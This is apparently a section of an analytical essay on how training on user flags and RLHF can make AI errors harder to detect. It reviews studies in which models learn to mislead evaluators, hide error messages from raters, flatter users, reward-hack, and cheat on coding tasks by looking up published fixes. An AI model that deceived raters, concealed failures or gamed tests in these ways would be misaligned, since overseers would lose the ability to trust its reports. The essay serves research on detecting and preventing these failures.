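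Some companies train on users' reactions but don't count silence as approval. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method by Han and colleagues (2025) that trains a reward model to predict whether a user will react positively. The method presumably counts silence against an answer, so it avoids rewarding every unnoticed error, but it favours answers that people enjoy. Han and colleagues reported improvements in live use, but also pressure towards *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

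### What training does to the flag log

Fixing only the errors that people notice makes a flag log less informative, as the earlier example of developers fixing crashes showed. Training can repeat this effect many times. Suppose each round removes 80% of the coding agent's remaining conspicuous failures and none of its subtle ones, and reviewers still notice 80% of the conspicuous failures and 10% of the subtle ones.

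| | Failures | Flags | Detection rate | Failures estimated from the original detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 725 | 300 | 41% | 725 |
| After one round | 465 | 92 | 20% | 222 |
| After two rounds | 413 | 50 | 12% | 122 |
| After three rounds | 403 | 42 | 10% | 102 |

If a company carefully measured its detection rate before training and kept using that figure, it would underestimate its failures by a factor of four after three rounds of training. Training on the log has made it a worse measure of the agent's failures, even though the reviewers are as attentive as before.

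In this example the agent really improves. Training could also make failures harder to notice without preventing them. Suppose one round turned 260 of the 325 conspicuous failures into subtle ones. The agent would still produce 725 failures, but flags would fall by 61%, to 118. Someone who looked only at the total number of flags would probably conclude that the training had worked. Sorting the flags by type would give a clue, because flagged subtle failures would rise from 40 to 66, unless training also made subtle failures harder to spot.

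The log can therefore shrink because training leaves behind the errors that raters miss, or because the model gets better at making errors look right. The second doesn't require any intent from the model, since training makes convincing wrong answers more common if they score higher than unconvincing ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Shapira and colleagues' similar analysis of flattery, in which training makes a model agree with users more if agreeable answers tend to get higher rewards.

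### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave the first clear experimental evidence of this effect on real people. They trained small language models with RLHF and compared how well people judged the models' answers before and after training.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own test cases if they wished. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

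The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other came from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests.

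| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points after training. Correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of all answers. If they flagged every wrong answer they didn't approve, flags on wrong answers would fall by between a quarter and almost a half with no change in the failure rate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

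The design also helps separate the two causes. The percentages in the table cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only one wrong answer, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument could have changed. The rise therefore can't have come from training removing the errors that were easier to notice and leaving the harder ones. Evaluators found the new arguments more consistent and their invented evidence more believable.

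In programming, both causes probably contributed. A program can be wrong in many ways, and after training the model made fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. They also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the program written after training passed 27% of the full set of tests and the one written before passed 58%, but only the later program passed every test the evaluator tried.

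Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the models misled people much less often than those trained on the imperfect rewards. RLHF's optimisation method alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training process had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so the language model usually couldn't learn which answer was right. The reward model never received the passages, so it couldn't check the answers. When the critics reran the original training, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

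Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original effects were probably much too large to represent ordinary RLHF.

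But they did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would judge the retrained model's remaining errors correctly. They also didn't do any new training for the programming task, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic, because human raters often can't check a long source either.

The experiment is still good evidence of what training does when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Subtle failures in a flag log resemble that situation, at least in that the reward can't distinguish them from correct answers. But when the model can find the right answer and the reward can recognise it, giving that answer is an easier way to get a high score than defending a wrong one. The size of the effect in a commercial system depends on how many of its tasks are of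 this second kind, which the experiment doesn't measure.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more technically true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording. The reported results don't include how many errors people caught, so they are better evidence of a link between approval and misleading language than of a particular fall in d.

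Training on the reactions of ordinary users may be riskier than training on paid raters' judgments. Chandna and colleagues accept that it has already led deployed systems to mislead people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the training caused those conversations.

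### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also reward a failure because they weren't shown it. For example, an agent may run hundreds of commands and return only a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when the model has full information but raters see only part of what happened.

In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can run the installation with an option that discards error messages. If the log then contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether it failed or the agent never tried it.

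A rater can reward an agent for hiding errors even when they suspect it of doing so. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 points, a hidden failure −6 because the user finds out later, and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability h will score it −6h on average, which is better than −5 unless h is above 83%. If they think half of such logs conceal a failure, they will score them −3 on average, so the agent still does better by hiding its errors.

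Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the model raises its apparent performance while making raters overestimate its real performance more than they would an ideal model's. In *overjustification*, the model gives up some real performance so that raters underestimate that performance less. For instance, an agent might print a long, unwanted log because the rater would otherwise doubt that an installation had succeeded.

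They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a model that maximises raters' impressions but isn't truly optimal must do at least one of these things, relative to a truly optimal model that doesn't maximise those impressions. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who form consistent beliefs about what they can't see. Real raters are less consistent, which is unlikely to reduce the problem.

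One possible correction is to model what the rater saw and believed, and use that to infer what they value. This has limits even if the model of the rater is perfect. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. The rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so we can't infer from them that the rater dislikes one of the cases. This is an identification failure like the one in the flag log.

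Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action. The correction found the best action in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback wasn't enough to determine the best action. The cases were tiny and used a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly, so a company would find the correction much harder to apply.

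### Feedback from ordinary conversations

People also object in words, by telling a chatbot it is wrong or rephrasing a request. The company can collect this feedback for free, and it is more informative than a thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such feedback in two public collections of conversations and found it noisy as a training signal.

In 109 conversations where every user message after the first was labelled, more than half of those messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes came from users who had persuaded the model to produce harmful content, so a model trained to repeat whatever people praised would learn to produce some of that content too.

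GPT-4o-mini, used as an automatic detector with the researchers' improved prompt, also missed much of the feedback. It found 36% of the messages they had labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out had that label. A company that builds its flag log this way has a second detection rate to account for, because the software can miss a complaint even when a user has noticed the error and reported it. Newer models may well do better.

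Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the answers that drew complaints, using the content of those complaints, and trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such results partly reflect a problem with the AI judges that compare answers. They had two models revise faulty answers, with and without feedback, and checked whether each revision fixed the fault.

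| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Deliberately planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then selected cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. For real complaints, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the worse answer in the rest. Still, a company that filtered its training data with such a judge would discard many corrections that users helped make.

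The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. For real complaints, a revision counted as "fixed" if it addressed the feedback, which favours a model that has read the feedback. A human check agreed closely with the automatic verdicts on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints. Only about 48% of the real complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error the model should avoid with other people.

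The two studies are compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the feedback to use in revising a particular answer, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on large collections of revised answers and tested the model on new questions. A complaint can contain information that no AI judge has and still be hard to turn into a general lesson. Neither study helps with errors that users never noticed.

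### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to record "examined and approved" separately from silence. Alibaba's Qwen team tried something similar with a coding agent in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They divided the agent's work into spans that drew positive, negative or neutral feedback. Training encouraged the positive spans, discouraged the negative ones and had the agent imitate the neutral ones. The agent solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems checked by tests, compared with 54.2% when training imitated everything equally. On an internal benchmark, the share solved rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

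These are substantial gains, measured by something other than users' opinions. But the experiment didn't isolate the value of separating neutral spans from positive ones, and imitating neutral spans still copies any errors that nobody noticed. Trusting an approval also requires evidence that someone looked. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, most people approved a clearly dangerous one. Instead of relying on a click, a system could log whether the reviewer opened the file or ran the program.

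Another option is to weight each flag by the inverse of the estimated detection rate, as in methods for positive-unlabeled data. In the coding example, each flagged subtle failure would count as ten. The weights are only as reliable as the estimated detection rates, and no weight helps with a kind of error that nobody flags. None of the training experiments described here tested this remedy. The Qwen team found that a simpler weighting scheme was very sensitive to the choice of weight. Giving negative spans a weight of 0.8 raised the average benchmark score from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%.

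Better review addresses the problem more directly, if it reveals errors that raters would otherwise miss. Chandna and colleagues' retraining with full passages is an encouraging example, although they gave the passages to both the language model and the reward model, so the better reward may not explain all of the improvement. The Qwen team also began checking task quality and monitoring how its agent solved programming problems, instead of relying only on whether the final code passed its tests. The share of problems the agent solved by cheating, for example by looking up the published fix, fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

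Not every aid has this effect. In the web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an improved checklist made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. A detector based on a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model, it did little better than chance. Models could also make review easier by reporting their own failures, but *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that such reports are unstable under reinforcement learning.

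Whatever the training method, the company needs a separate way to measure the result. Holding back some conversations is not enough if the same kind of judge scores them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot whose developers kept training and evaluation conversations apart. For version 12, the reward model for user traffic scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But in a live test, people who used the chatbot engaged with it 2.9% less than before. There had been a warning: a reward model for internal conversations had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The developers were aiming for engagement, not correctness, but a company that judges correctness with its own reward model could make the same mistake.

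A fresh random audit of the trained model's unflagged outputs avoids this if the auditors have enough time and information to find errors that ordinary reviewers miss. In the coding example, audits of 500 unflagged outputs would find about 22 failures before training and about 18 after three rounds, while flags fell from 300 to 42. The company could then train on the failures the auditors found, giving the agent its first training signal about subtle errors, but the next audit would have to use new outputs.
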